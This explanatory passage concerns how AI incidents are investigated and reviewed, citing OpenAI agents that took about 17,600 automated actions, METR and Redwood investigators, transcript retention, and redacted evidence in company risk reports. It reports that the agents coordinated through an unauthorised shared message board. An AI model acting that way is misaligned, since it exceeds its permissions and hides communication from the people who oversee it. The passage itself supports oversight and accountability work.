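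The incident also shows why developers should not shorten transcripts too soon. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. A rule that shortened transcripts after a few days could have destroyed evidence before anyone knew it was needed. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At ten seconds per action, reading them all would take about 49 hours.

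Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to the introduction to their findings, reposted by beSpacific (2026), the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. To study this, an investigator needs the messages and the links between agents as well as each agent's actions. The investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents during training.

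Reviewers sometimes have only a company's own report to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers in this position can test a report's reasoning but can't check whether it left out important transcripts. Four days before the review was published, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic would give METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work under the earlier terms.

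Giving investigators more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing.
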